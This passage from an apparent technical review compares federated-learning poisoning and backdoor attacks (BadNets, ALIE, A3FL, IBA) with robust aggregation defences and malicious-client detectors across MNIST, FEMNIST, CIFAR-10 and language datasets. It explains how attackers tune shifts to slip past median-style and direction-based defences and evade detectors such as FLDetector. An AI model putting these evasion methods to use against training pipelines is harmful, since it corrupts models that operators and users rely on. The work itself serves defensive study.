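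In the seven data-poisoning attacks, malicious clients train on corrupted data, and in some cases they also alter the training or enlarge their updates. The Spearman correlation between the attacks' rankings on MNIST and CIFAR-10 is +0.54 (the squared rank differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/336). BadNets, in which every malicious client plants the same trigger, ranked first on both datasets, with an average success rate of 73.3% on MNIST and 74.2% on CIFAR-10. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which splits the trigger into pieces among the malicious clients, rose from sixth on MNIST to second on CIFAR-10 (39.6% to 63.3%). Alternating minimisation, in which the attacker switches between training the backdoor and making its update look ordinary, fell from 43.0% to 5.1%.

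Zhang and colleagues attribute these differences to how many settings an attacker has to choose. BadNets and DBA need little tuning, while attacks with several settings may fail when the dataset changes. If so, an attack may do poorly on a second dataset only because nobody re-tuned it.

### The defence ranking

Zhang and colleagues could not run one of the 17 defences, FoolsGold, on CIFAR-10, because its settings did not suit the new dataset. Mouri and colleagues likewise found that FoolsGold's performance varied widely between datasets. The other 16, together with the plain mean, give the following accuracies under model poisoning, with ranks in brackets:

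| Defence | What the server does | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | weights updates by agreement with its own | 92.0 (1) | 72.0 (1) |
| DnC | drops updates that stand out along the main direction of variation | 83.3 (2) | 69.8 (2) |
| Norm clipping | shortens long updates | 77.9 (3) | 65.4 (7) |
| FLAME | groups updates by direction, clips them, adds noise | 76.6 (4) | 67.4 (4) |
| SignGuard | groups updates by their mix of plus and minus signs | 74.2 (5) | 65.6 (6) |
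| Auror | groups clients by a few telling parameters | 73.8 (6) | 55.8 (14) |
| Median | takes the middle value of each parameter | 72.5 (7) | 68.8 (3) |
| CRFL | clips and adds noise | 68.9 (8) | 51.4 (16) |
| Centred clipping | clips around the previous combined update | 66.8 (9) | 61.9 (10) |
| DeepSight | groups updates by signs of similar training data | 66.3 (10) | 52.9 (15) |
| Plain mean | averages everything | 62.4 (11) | 57.2 (13) |
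| RFA | finds the point with the smallest total distance to the updates | 59.5 (12) | 66.8 (5) |
| Trimmed mean | drops the extremes of each parameter | 59.1 (13) | 61.8 (11) |
| Krum | keeps the update closest to its neighbours | 58.4 (14) | 60.2 (12) |
| Multi-Krum | averages several of Krum's best | 57.2 (15) | 64.6 (8) |
| Bulyan | selects with Krum, then trims | 56.4 (16) | 63.0 (9) |
| Bucketing | averages small groups, then applies Krum | 38.5 (17) | 41.1 (17) |

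The squared rank differences add up to 346, so ρ = 1 − 2,076/4,896 = +0.58. DeepSight's CIFAR-10 average covers only three of the four combinations of algorithm and data split, but leaving DeepSight out raises ρ only slightly, to +0.61.

Most of the agreement between the MNIST and CIFAR-10 rankings comes from the two best defences and the worst one, which were the same on both datasets. Without these three (FLTrust, DnC and Bucketing), the correlation drops to about +0.24, well short of the 0.54 threshold for 14 methods. The MNIST ranking therefore predicted the order of the rest poorly. The thresholds also assume that the methods are independent, but Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and Bucketing share the same core, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 17 independent methods would provide.

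Even when the rankings on the two datasets are positively correlated, a defence can do better than the plain mean (no defence) on one and worse on the other. This happened with eight of the 16 defences, so MNIST results correctly predicted whether a defence would beat the mean on CIFAR-10 only half the time. RFA, trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan did worse than the mean on MNIST and better on CIFAR-10, while Auror, CRFL and DeepSight did the opposite. Several of the gaps are only three or four points, so some of these results might change in a repeat run.

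### What the averages hide

The attack averages combine results for identical and heterogeneous client data, which differ greatly on MNIST. With FedOpt, average accuracy under Min-Sum fell 66.5 points, from 91.0% on identical data to 24.5% on heterogeneous data. Without an attack, it fell only seven points. Across the benchmark's 32 comparisons between MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same attack, algorithm and type of split, the largest difference is 46.8 points. How MNIST is divided among clients could therefore matter more than whether the dataset is MNIST or CIFAR-10.

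Separate correlations for the eight attacks show the effect on rankings:

| Comparison | FedSGD | FedOpt |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, identical data | +0.60 | +0.04 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, heterogeneous data | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Identical and heterogeneous data, both MNIST | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| Identical and heterogeneous data, both CIFAR-10 | +0.93 | +0.95 |

None of the four comparisons between datasets is as negative as the −0.49 from the overall averages. The overall figure gives most weight to the settings with the largest swings, such as Min-Sum on heterogeneous digit data, so it doesn't describe any individual setting that was tested. None of the four comparisons passes the 0.74 threshold for eight attacks.

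The last two rows of the table are more informative. On CIFAR-10, the attacks rank in almost the same order whether the data split is identical or heterogeneous. On MNIST, the ranking from the identical split did not help predict the ranking from the heterogeneous split, even though the digits and the network were the same. An MNIST ranking is therefore a weak basis for predictions about CIFAR-10, since it may not hold even for a different split of MNIST.

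Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to the wider spread of honest updates on heterogeneous data, which lets Min-Max and Min-Sum move malicious updates further from the honest ones. These were among the weakest attacks on identically distributed MNIST data and the two strongest on heterogeneous data. By the same reasoning, they should also become much more harmful on CIFAR-10. With FedOpt they did not, and accuracy under Min-Sum fell only from 73.9% to 71.3%, so the spread of updates is evidently not the whole explanation.

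The defences ranked more consistently across the two datasets than the attacks did. Under FedSGD, the correlation between the defences' MNIST and CIFAR-10 rankings is +0.54 with identical data and also +0.54 with heterogeneous data.

### Why ALIE changed places

ALIE shows one of the clearest reversals, lowering average accuracy by 37.5 points on MNIST but only 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Part of the reason is how the attacker chooses how far to shift its malicious updates from the honest ones.

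The attacker sends a value *z* standard deviations from the honest mean, and wants *z* to be as large as possible while that value still ends up as the median. Suppose there are 50 clients, of which the attacker controls 10:

1. A majority is 26 clients, so the attacker needs 16 honest clients on its side, meaning that their values lie even further out than its own.
2. The other 24 of the 40 honest clients, or 60%, then lie on the near side of the malicious value.
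3. In a normal distribution, 60% of values lie below a point about 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, so *z* is about 0.25.

ALIE calculates *z*, the number of standard deviations between the attacker's value and the mean, from only the number of clients and the number of attackers. With the same numbers of each, *z* would be 0.25 whatever the task, network or learning rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute ALIE's weakness on CIFAR-10 to the small values of *z* that this formula produces, and recommend tuning *z* by hand.

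That explains why the attack could be too weak on CIFAR-10, but not why it did so much damage on MNIST. The paper that introduced the attack makes the result more puzzling. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, shifted every client's parameters by the same number of standard deviations, with no defence in place, and recorded the best accuracy each model reached:

| *z* | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
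|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| 0.5 | 89.0 | 28.4 |
| 1 | 82.4 | 20.9 |
| 1.5 | 77.8 | 17.5 |

With a shift of 0.5 standard deviations (*z* = 0.5), the MNIST model lost 7 points and the CIFAR-10 model lost 31. Baruch and colleagues explain that MNIST is so simple that clients quickly agree on the direction of each step, which keeps the standard deviation, and therefore the shift, small. Clients disagree more on CIFAR-10, so the same *z* produces a larger shift.

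By this reasoning, ALIE should have been stronger on CIFAR-10 in FLPoison too. Several differences between the two experiments might explain the conflict. On CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues trained a seven-layer network with about a million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1, while Zhang and colleagues trained the much larger ResNet-18 at 0.01. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time. Running both networks on both datasets over a range of *z* would show whether the images or the training set-up caused the reversal.

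Papers that report results for "ALIE" may also use attacks of different strengths. The formula in the first version of Baruch and colleagues' paper gives a *z* of about 0.47 for 10 attackers among 50 clients. A later formula, which a reviewer wrote out in comments published by NeurIPS (2019), gives the 0.25 above. When testing defences, Baruch and colleagues set *z* by hand to 1.5 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10.

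With these larger values, the defences ranked in the same order on both datasets. The plain mean lost the least accuracy, followed by trimmed mean, Bulyan and Krum. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious, they lost 28%, 45%, 52% and 66% of their accuracy respectively. Four methods would fall into the same order by chance only once in 24 tries, and the order also fits how the methods work. Krum keeps a single update, and it may keep a malicious one that lies close to the centre. The mean dilutes malicious updates with honest ones, so 20% of clients pushing by one standard deviation move the average by only 0.2 standard deviations. The order would not hold against an attacker who sends huge values, because the mean cannot withstand them.

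### Backdoor defences on other datasets

The strongest correlation between MNIST and CIFAR-10 rankings in FLPoison, +0.79, is for defences against data poisoning. It excludes FoolsGold and DeepSight, which lack complete CIFAR-10 results. Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and FLAME were among the best six on both datasets, while the plain mean, trimmed mean and the clipping defences did poorly on both. For data poisoning, MNIST was therefore a useful guide to which kinds of defence to pursue.

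The MNIST ranking could serve as a guide because the results were well spread out, with average attack success rates from 18.8% to 81.2%. Other experiments lack that spread. In *FedSurrogate* (2026), most defences kept the average success rate on MNIST well below 1%. When the ceiling problem leaves every method between 0% and 1%, their order is mostly random variation, and comparing it with the order on a harder dataset is uninformative.

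CIFAR-10 is also a limited guide to harder or more realistic tasks. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark of backdoors in federated learning without a central server, includes IBA, an attack that uses an optimised trigger. On CIFAR-10, IBA's success rate exceeded 67% against every defence, with both identically distributed and heterogeneous data. On GTSRB, which also consists of colour photographs, but of traffic signs, six of those defences held it below 10% when the data were identically distributed. FLPoison has no text data, but *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers both images and language.

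### The two defences that stayed on top

FLTrust and DnC came first and second against model poisoning on both datasets.

In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and uses the resulting update as a reference. It weights each client's update by the cosine of the angle between that update and the reference, and replaces negative weights with zero. An update that points in the same direction as the reference gets a weight of 1, one at 60 degrees gets 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more gets 0. Before averaging, the server rescales every client's update to the length of the reference, so a malicious client can't increase its influence by sending a very long update.

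FLTrust's reference comes from the current task and round, which probably helps the defence carry over, because the server does not have to guess how spread out honest updates will be on a new dataset. In the worst of the four settings, FLTrust kept 88.3% accuracy on MNIST and 69.3% on CIFAR-10. It did not always lead, though, and with FedOpt on CIFAR-10 it came about sixth, four or five points behind DnC.

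FLTrust was less stable against data poisoning. It had the lowest average attack success rate on MNIST, at 18.8%, but its rate on CIFAR-10 was 46.3%, the eighth lowest of the 16 methods. A malicious client can train on mostly honest data and still plant a backdoor, so its update may point in nearly the same direction as the server's.

The server also needs clean data that resemble the clients' data. Zhang and colleagues gave it data from the same distribution as the clients', and Mouri and colleagues credit the trusted dataset for FLTrust's resistance to their attack. The operator of a phone keyboard would need a trustworthy sample of what its users type, which is the data federated learning is meant to avoid collecting. If the sample missed some groups of users, their honest updates might point away from the server's reference update and lose influence.

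DnC needs no clean data. The server takes a random subset of the parameters, finds the direction along which the updates vary most, and removes the updates that lie furthest out in that direction. Zhang and colleagues attribute its consistency to its lack of dataset-specific settings.

Although DnC ranks second, it reached only 52.3% on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD and heterogeneous data, barely above the plain mean's 51.1%. When honest clients differ a great deal, the direction of greatest variation may reflect their differences rather than the attack. An attacker who knows about DnC can also spread its changes over other directions. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) criticises DnC for checking only the dominant direction and so failing to limit the damage from attacks designed against it. None of the eight attacks in the ranking targets DnC specifically, so its high rank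 on both datasets is weak evidence of how it would perform against one that did.

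## Checking detectors of malicious clients on a second dataset

A detector is a defence that labels particular clients or updates as malicious and removes them. DnC is a simple detector because it throws out whole updates. In a simulation the experimenter knows who the attackers are, and so can count a detector's mistakes instead of inferring them from the final model's accuracy. Recall is the share of malicious updates that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious. An experimenter needs both, because a server that flagged every client would have a recall of 100%.

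### How FLDetector decides

The four researchers who built FedRecover also built FLDetector, and the two methods share a formula. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, start from the idea that an honest client's updates change predictably as the model moves, while an attacker's don't. In each round the server takes these steps:

1. It predicts each client's update as *g* + *H*(*w*′ − *w*), where *g* is the client's previous update and *w* and *w*′ are the previous and current models. It estimates *H* with L-BFGS from the last ten rounds. FedRecover estimates a separate *H* for each client, but FLDetector uses one for all of them.
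2. It measures the distance between the prediction and the update that arrives.
3. It divides each distance by the total for all clients, then averages the client's last ten results. This average is the client's suspicious score.
4. It uses the Gap statistic, which compares how tightly the scores cluster with how tightly random numbers would, to decide whether they form more than one group.
5. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups by score, removes the group with the higher average and restarts training. If they don't, it flags nobody.

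A made-up example with one parameter shows what affects the scores. The parameter has just changed from 1 to 2, and the server has estimated *H* as 2.

| Client | Previous update | Predicted | Sent | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, gradient 2(*w* − 3) | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Honest, gradient 2(*w* − 8) | −14 | −12 | −12 | 0 |
| Honest, gradient 6(*w* − 3) | −12 | −10 | −6 | 4 |
| Malicious, reverses 2(*w* − 3) | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

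The client in the second row sends updates far from everyone else's, but FLDetector does not flag it because it compares each client's updates with that client's earlier ones. The honest client in the third row gets the same suspicion score as the attacker because its gradient changes three times as fast as the shared *H* implies.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues prove that honest clients have lower expected scores than attackers who reverse their updates. The proof assumes that all clients have identically distributed data, so it doesn't cover FEMNIST.

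### Two opposite results on FEMNIST

The original experiments included FEMNIST. Zhang, Cao and colleagues made 28% of the clients malicious and tested every combination of four attacks and four aggregation rules, which gives 16 tests per dataset. They also ran a version without the *H* term, in which the server predicts that each client will repeat its previous update. The table shows the average share of clients that each version labelled correctly. A server that flagged no clients would label 72% of them correctly.

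| Dataset | Network | FLDetector | Without the *H* term | FLDetector tests with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | four-layer convolutional | 97% | 66% | 11 of 16 |
| FEMNIST | four-layer convolutional | 98% | 53% | 12 of 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 95% | 86% | 8 of 16 |

On FEMNIST, FLDetector caught every malicious client in all 16 tests and wrongly flagged at most 20% of the honest ones. With median aggregation, untargeted poisoning cut accuracy from 64.4% to 14.3%, and FLDetector brought it back to 63.2%.

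The conclusion about FLDetector held on all three datasets, but the benefit of adding its *H* term varied. The gain was 31 points on MNIST, 45 on FEMNIST and only 9 on CIFAR-10.

High recall didn't always stop an attack, even on MNIST. With plain averaging, FLDetector missed 11% of the malicious clients in a model-replacement attack, or about three of 28, and the attack success rate stayed at 99.6%. When the server used the median on CIFAR-10, two attackers using "A Little Is Enough" went undetected but did little harm.

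Khan and colleagues later got a very different result with FLDetector. They made the task harder by adding a little noise to the features or the labels, and trained with both FedSGD and FedAvg. FLDetector made no errors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On FEMNIST, it flagged no clients, malicious or honest, in any of the four combinations of noise type and training algorithm.

They blame heterogeneity, as they did for trimmed mean. The second row of the example suggests that this explanation is incomplete, since distance from other clients doesn't by itself change a client's score. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) gives a reason that fits the method better, which is that a single *H* has to suit every honest client and can't when their data differ a lot. The third row shows this problem.

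Neither explanation accounts for the original result, though, because Zhang, Cao and colleagues also used 300 real writers. The two experiments differ in several other ways:

- Khan and colleagues added noise.
- They made 20% of the clients malicious instead of 28%, which should have made detection easier if anything.
- Their standard FEMNIST run lasted 200 rounds, compared with 2,000 in the original.

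They relied on the original paper for results without noise and didn't report a FEMNIST run without noise. That run would show whether the noise caused the failure or FLDetector already failed in their set-up without it. A detector that flags no clients has found only one group of scores at step 4. Overlapping scores would produce that result, but a fault in the implementation might too.

Other re-tests make the original result look optimistic. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector was inaccurate in many cases, and also attributes this to heterogeneous data. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* adds that averaging scores over past rounds makes it hard to catch a client that has only just turned malicious. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), detectors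 in general often misclassify honest clients, especially when untargeted and targeted attacks occur together.

FLDetector's perfect score on MNIST didn't hold up under a different attack either. Khan and colleagues designed an attack to evade FLDetector, which then missed every malicious client in seven of eight MNIST settings and 80% of them in the eighth. FLDetector did somewhat better on CIFAR-10, where it caught them all in two of the eight settings and missed them all in one.

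### Other signals of a malicious update

Three methods from the defence ranking, FLAME, DeepSight and Multi-Krum, can also be used to detect malicious clients. FLAME and DeepSight cluster the clients' updates, while Multi-Krum flags the updates furthest from their nearest neighbours.

In BackdoorIndicator, the server teaches the model a harmless extra task before sending it to clients, using images unlike the normal data. Honest training tends to erase this task, while backdoor training tends to preserve it, so a client whose model still performs it well looks suspicious.

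### Six detectors on small and larger images

BackFed, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, includes these four along with FLDetector and RFLBAT, which reduces the updates to a few main directions before clustering them. The benchmark supports MNIST, but its published image results are for FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, so this section uses FEMNIST to represent small greyscale images.

| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
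|---|---|---|
| Network | LeNet | ResNet-18 |
| Clients | 3,550 writers | 100, Dirichlet split with parameter 0.5 |
| Clients per round | 30 | 10 |
| Fixed trigger | 4 × 4 pixels | 5 × 5 pixels |

Dao and colleagues train each model until it converges before the attack begins. The attacker then controls 10% of the clients and poisons 20 of the 64 images in each training batch. The server picks clients at random each round, so malicious clients take part only when they are picked. The attack lasts 300 rounds on CIFAR-10, while the FEMNIST detector results cover 100 rounds.

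These are the results for the fixed trigger, in per cent:

| Detector | FEMNIST recall | CIFAR-10 recall | FEMNIST precision | CIFAR-10 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | 93.7 | 10.4 | 58.1 | 6.7 |
| FLAME | 69.4 | 11.5 | 13.5 | 4.1 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 42.7 | 66.6 | 29.5 | 10.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 26.3 | 83.0 | 26.3 | 83.0 |
| RFLBAT | 23.5 | 36.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| FLDetector | 21.4 | 20.0 | 10.6 | 40.0 |

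DeepSight was the best detector on FEMNIST but had the lowest recall on CIFAR-10, while Multi-Krum rose from fourth to first. The rank correlation between recall on the two datasets is −0.49. This is not significant at the 5% level, which requires an absolute value of about 0.89 with six detectors. For the other four attacks in the benchmark, the correlation ranges from −0.66 to +0.03. These results don't prove that the order reverses, but they don't support choosing a detector for CIFAR-10 by its FEMNIST score.

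Dao and colleagues calculate precision only for rounds that contain at least one attacker. In those rounds, about 10% of the updates on FEMNIST and 15% on CIFAR-10 are malicious, so flagging updates at random would give about the same precision. FLDetector's 10.6% on FEMNIST is therefore no better than guessing. FLAME and DeepSight did worse than guessing on CIFAR-10 because they flagged a larger share of the honest updates than of the malicious ones.

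A detector like that can make an attack more effective. If one of ten updates is malicious and the server wrongly discards five honest ones, the attacker's share of the average doubles. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose from 58.2% with no defence to 68.2% with DeepSight, 81.6% with BackdoorIndicator and 84.2% with FLAME. Multi-Krum reduced it to 12.2%.

Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't have. Multi-Krum flags exactly that many updates, so its precision and recall are always equal.

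FLDetector needs a recent history for each client, but with 30 of the 3,550 writers (the clients) taking part per round, each writer takes part only about once every 118 rounds. Its recall and precision also hardly changed from one attack to another, so its decisions evidently depended little on what the attackers sent. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of FLDetector's method, but it suggests the method could work poorly with phones, which may also take part only rarely.

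Dao and colleagues don't explain why DeepSight and Multi-Krum changed places, and several things besides the images could have caused it. FLAME and DeepSight cluster the clients' updates, and on CIFAR-10 they had only ten per round, a third as many as on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that FLAME's clustering is sensitive to settings such as the minimum cluster size. Multi-Krum may have done poorly on FEMNIST because real writers differ so much that their honest updates have no close neighbours. Running CIFAR-10 with 30 clients per round would be an easy way to test whether the number of updates explains the clustering methods' results.

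### Aggregation rules changed with the trigger

Against the fixed-trigger attack, the aggregation rules in BackFed carried over much better than the detectors. The table gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack for two kinds of trigger. The trigger in an edge-case attack is an unusual kind of image that honest clients rarely or never have, so honest training does little to correct the attacker's label.

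| Aggregation rule | Fixed, FEMNIST | Fixed, CIFAR-10 | Edge-case, FEMNIST | Edge-case, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 65.2 | 58.2 | 91.6 | 46.6 |
| Median | 26.4 | 59.5 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| RFA | 99.4 | 81.0 | 96.5 | 54.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 85.6 | 82.6 | 93.0 | 57.3 |
| Krum | 0.2 | 5.1 | 96.5 | 32.5 |
| FoolsGold | 98.3 | 86.5 | 95.0 | 14.5 |
| Robust learning rate | 0.2 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
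| Norm clipping | 66.9 | 48.9 | 93.8 | 46.8 |

Robust learning rate, which hasn't come up before, reverses the model's step for any parameter on which too few clients agree about the direction.

With the fixed trigger, the rank correlation between the datasets was +0.83, above the 0.74 threshold for eight methods, and Krum and robust learning rate were the two best methods on both. With edge-case attacks, the correlation was only +0.17. These attacks succeeded against Krum 96.5% of the time on FEMNIST and 32.5% on CIFAR-10. Part of that gap may come from the attack, because the attacker has to find different unusual images for each dataset, and the plain mean was also far more vulnerable on FEMNIST.

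Krum's pattern of error reversed when Dao and colleagues had all the attackers enlarge their updates and attack in the same round. The attack success rate against Krum was 0.6% on the handwriting data and 75.8% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the CIFAR-10 failure to the enlarged updates being far from the honest ones but close to each other, since Krum selects updates with close neighbours. The median also failed only on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate was 49.8%, compared with 0.7% on the handwriting data.

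These results show that a defence can fail on an easier dataset and work on a harder one, the reverse of what researchers usually worry about. Someone who used FEMNIST to screen detectors would have kept DeepSight and dropped Multi-Krum, the most effective of the six on CIFAR-10. Failure on small images is therefore a safe reason to discard a defence only if the experimenter knows why it failed and expects the same cause in the larger system.

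The distributed backdoor attack can't contribute to this comparison because it runs into the ceiling problem again. On FEMNIST it succeeded only 0.2% of the time with no defence, and at most 0.3% of the time under any rule in the table. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 37.8% of the time with no defence, and between 1.8% and 61.6% of the time under the different rules.

### Optimised triggers have less room on small images

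Some attackers optimise the trigger instead of using a fixed square. In A3FL, one malicious client adjusts the trigger's pixels to make the current model respond to them as strongly as possible, then shares the result with the other malicious clients. IBA trains a second network to generate the trigger.

Dao and colleagues found that such triggers work less well on FEMNIST, and attribute this to its small greyscale images, which leave the attacker less to adjust. A 4 × 4 grey patch contains 16 numbers, compared with 75 in a 5 × 5 colour patch.

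Their figures support this for A3FL, whose average success rate with plain averaging was 96.9% on CIFAR-10 and 60.1% on FEMNIST. A3FL beat the fixed trigger by 39 points on CIFAR-10 but lost to it by five on FEMNIST. An experimenter who had only FEMNIST's handwriting data would conclude that optimising the trigger isn't worth the effort.

IBA fell much less, from 100% to 97.6%. Its generator can alter the whole image, which may explain why the smaller format affected it so little. The two set-ups differ in more than image size, so shrinking the CIFAR-10 photographs and removing their colour would be a more direct test.

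Optimised triggers also limit what a detector can achieve. On CIFAR-10, IBA's trigger fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything, because the generator found patterns the clean model already associated with the target class. A detector can't fix this weakness by removing malicious updates, because honest training produced it. Although Multi-Krum caught 82% of IBA's malicious updates, the attack still succeeded every time.

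Published results for these attacks may also be too high because of bugs in the code. Dao and colleagues found that the official A3FL code allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became much weaker when they corrected it. In a later version of their paper, they report that bugs inflated the published performance of several attacks.

### When a low attack rate means a broken model

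A low attack success rate can come from a model that no longer works as well as from a good defence. For example, a model that gives the same answer to every picture has an attack success rate of 0%, unless that answer is the attacker's target. Robust learning rate therefore may not be the best defence, although it looks like the best in the aggregation table.

Dao and colleagues measured accuracy separately, by training a model from scratch with each rule and no attacker:

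| Aggregation rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 74.8 |
| Norm clipping | 73.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8 |
| RFA | 68.9 |
| Krum | 68.2 |
| Median | 54.1 |
| Robust learning rate | 27.9 |
| FoolsGold | 10.2 |

These figures are almost certainly for CIFAR-10, although they appear under a heading for FEMNIST results. The 74.8% for plain averaging is close to the 74.0% that Dao and colleagues report elsewhere for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. FoolsGold's 10.2% is about what uniform guessing would give with CIFAR-10's ten classes, whereas guessing among FEMNIST's 62 classes would give under 2%.

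On that reading, robust learning rate lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 47 points, a loss few operators would accept to block a backdoor. Its protection was also unsteady. Against the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds but peaked at 100%.

However, the accuracy and attack figures come from different runs. In the attack runs, Dao and colleagues started with a model already trained with plain averaging and trained it for 300 rounds with the defence before the attack began. The attacked model may therefore have performed better than the one trained from scratch. Knowing how much of the low attack rate was real protection would require the attacked model's clean accuracy from the same rounds as the attack rate. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) likewise recommends security measures that consider how useful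 the model remains.

BackdoorIndicator caught 99.2% of malicious updates in the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10. But in rounds with no attackers, it also flagged 99.1% of the honest updates, and the model's accuracy was 61.3%, the lowest with any of the six detectors.

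## Allowing for the number of clients and the share of attackers

An experimenter who moves from MNIST to a real language task usually changes the population of clients as well as the data. The standard MNIST experiment has about 100 simulated clients, and often all of them take part in every round. A language dataset built from real users can have hundreds of thousands, of whom the server hears from a few dozen at a time. The set-ups in Dao and colleagues' BackFed benchmark, along with the Stack Overflow set-up of Khan and colleagues, show the range:

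| Dataset | Clients | Drawn per round | Average gap between a client's turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 10 | 10 rounds |
| FEMNIST characters | 3,550 | 30 | 118 rounds |
| Reddit comments | 83,293 | 100 | 833 rounds |
| Stack Overflow posts | 342,477 | 50 | 6,850 rounds |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 660,120 | 50 | 13,202 rounds |

If an attack works on MNIST but fails on Reddit, the reason may be that the attackers were rarely selected for training rounds, rather than the switch to language data.

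### How often the server picks an attacker

If 100 clients all take part in every round and 20% of them are malicious, each round includes 20 attackers. If the server instead draws 50 clients at random from a very large population, the chance that a round contains no attacker is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, where *p* is the malicious share. If 1% of clients are malicious, this chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

| Malicious share | Average attackers among 50 clients | Rounds with no attacker | Malicious updates in 1,500 rounds |
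|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | almost none | 15,000 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 7.7% | 3,750 |
| 2% | 1 | 36.4% | 1,500 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 60.5% | 750 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 95.1% | 75 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 99.5% | 7.5 |

Sampling also makes the number of attackers vary from round to round. With a 20% share, the average is ten, but about 42% of rounds contain more than ten. Trimmed mean and Krum need the server to allow for a set number of attackers, so a server that allows for the average will allow for too few in those rounds. Many experimenters avoid the problem by telling the server the true number each time. This gives the defence a small advantage when the same 100 clients always take part, but a much larger one when the number of attackers keeps changing.

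### The Stack Overflow experiment

Khan and colleagues trained the LSTM on next-word prediction for 1,500 rounds with the Stack Overflow users, some of whom carried out the Stat-Opt attack. The server used the plain mean, with no defence. The attack did clear damage when 20% of users were malicious, but the damage shrank as that share fell and disappeared at low shares. They say it disappears at 5% in one sentence and at 2% in another, so 2% is the safer figure to use.

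By their rounded count, a 20% share would mean compromising about 60,000 devices, which they consider impractical. On this view, an MNIST experiment with 20% malicious clients exaggerates the danger to a large language application.

But sampling alone can't explain the result. At a share just under 2%, nearly two-thirds of rounds contain an attacker, and a single attacker who sends a large enough update can ruin a plain mean. The attackers in this experiment probably sent updates of moderate size. The server also used Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to the size of recent updates, which may have weakened the attack. The experiment therefore shows only that one attack did no damage at these shares, not that the plain mean is safe.

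### The argument that production systems are already robust

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue against testing with 20% malicious clients. They argue that an attacker who tampers directly with updates could realistically control at most 0.01% of the clients in a large system, because the attacker must break into each device and keep control of it. An attacker who only corrupts training data could reach 0.1%. Earlier papers on untargeted poisoning had used 20% to 50%.

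Their argument is mostly about cost. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so 25% of its clients would be 250 million phones. An attacker could buy devices for about $25 each, rent a network of hacked ones, or take over a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and keep the code working as the training software changed. Anyone able to do all this could make more money from bank fraud or stolen passwords. An insider at the app's developer might control 10% or more of the clients, but would probably control the server too.

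The cost argument concerns the number of devices, but their share of the population depends on the size of the application. At $25 each, 60,000 devices would cost $1.5 million. They would make up almost a fifth of the Stack Overflow population but only 0.006% of Gboard's. A limit of 0.01% may therefore suit Gboard but be far too low for an application with a few thousand users.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these shares on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes. To get a larger population, they split each FEMNIST writer's data into ten clients. With the plain mean, their introduction gives these accuracies:

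| Dataset | Clients | Drawn per round | No attack | 0.1% corrupt their data | 0.01% tamper with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The losses are smaller than those in earlier papers, but ten points on FEMNIST and nine on Purchase are not negligible. The FEMNIST figure is uncertain, because the results section of the same paper gives the loss from tampering as about two points. The CIFAR-10 figure also needs care, because an attacker share of 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, which can't describe a fixed group of attackers.

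Khan and colleagues note that these losses occurred with 0.01% attackers, while theirs disappeared below 2%, and they use this difference to argue for datasets designed for federated learning. But FEMNIST was also designed for federated learning. The attack is a likelier reason for the difference, since Shejwalkar and colleagues let attackers multiply their updates by as much as 10²⁰ when the server uses the plain mean. They report that the model stops learning once the server has picked one attacker.

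Their measure of damage misses part of this. They compare the *highest* accuracy the model reaches at any point in training, with and without the attack. At a share of 0.01%, the FEMNIST run of 500 rounds would include 2.5 malicious updates on average, and about 92% of such runs would include at least one. A model could reach 80% accuracy, be ruined in the next round, and still be scored at 80%. The measure suits an operator who saves earlier versions of the model and can tell which was best, but it understates the damage for anyone who deploys the final version.

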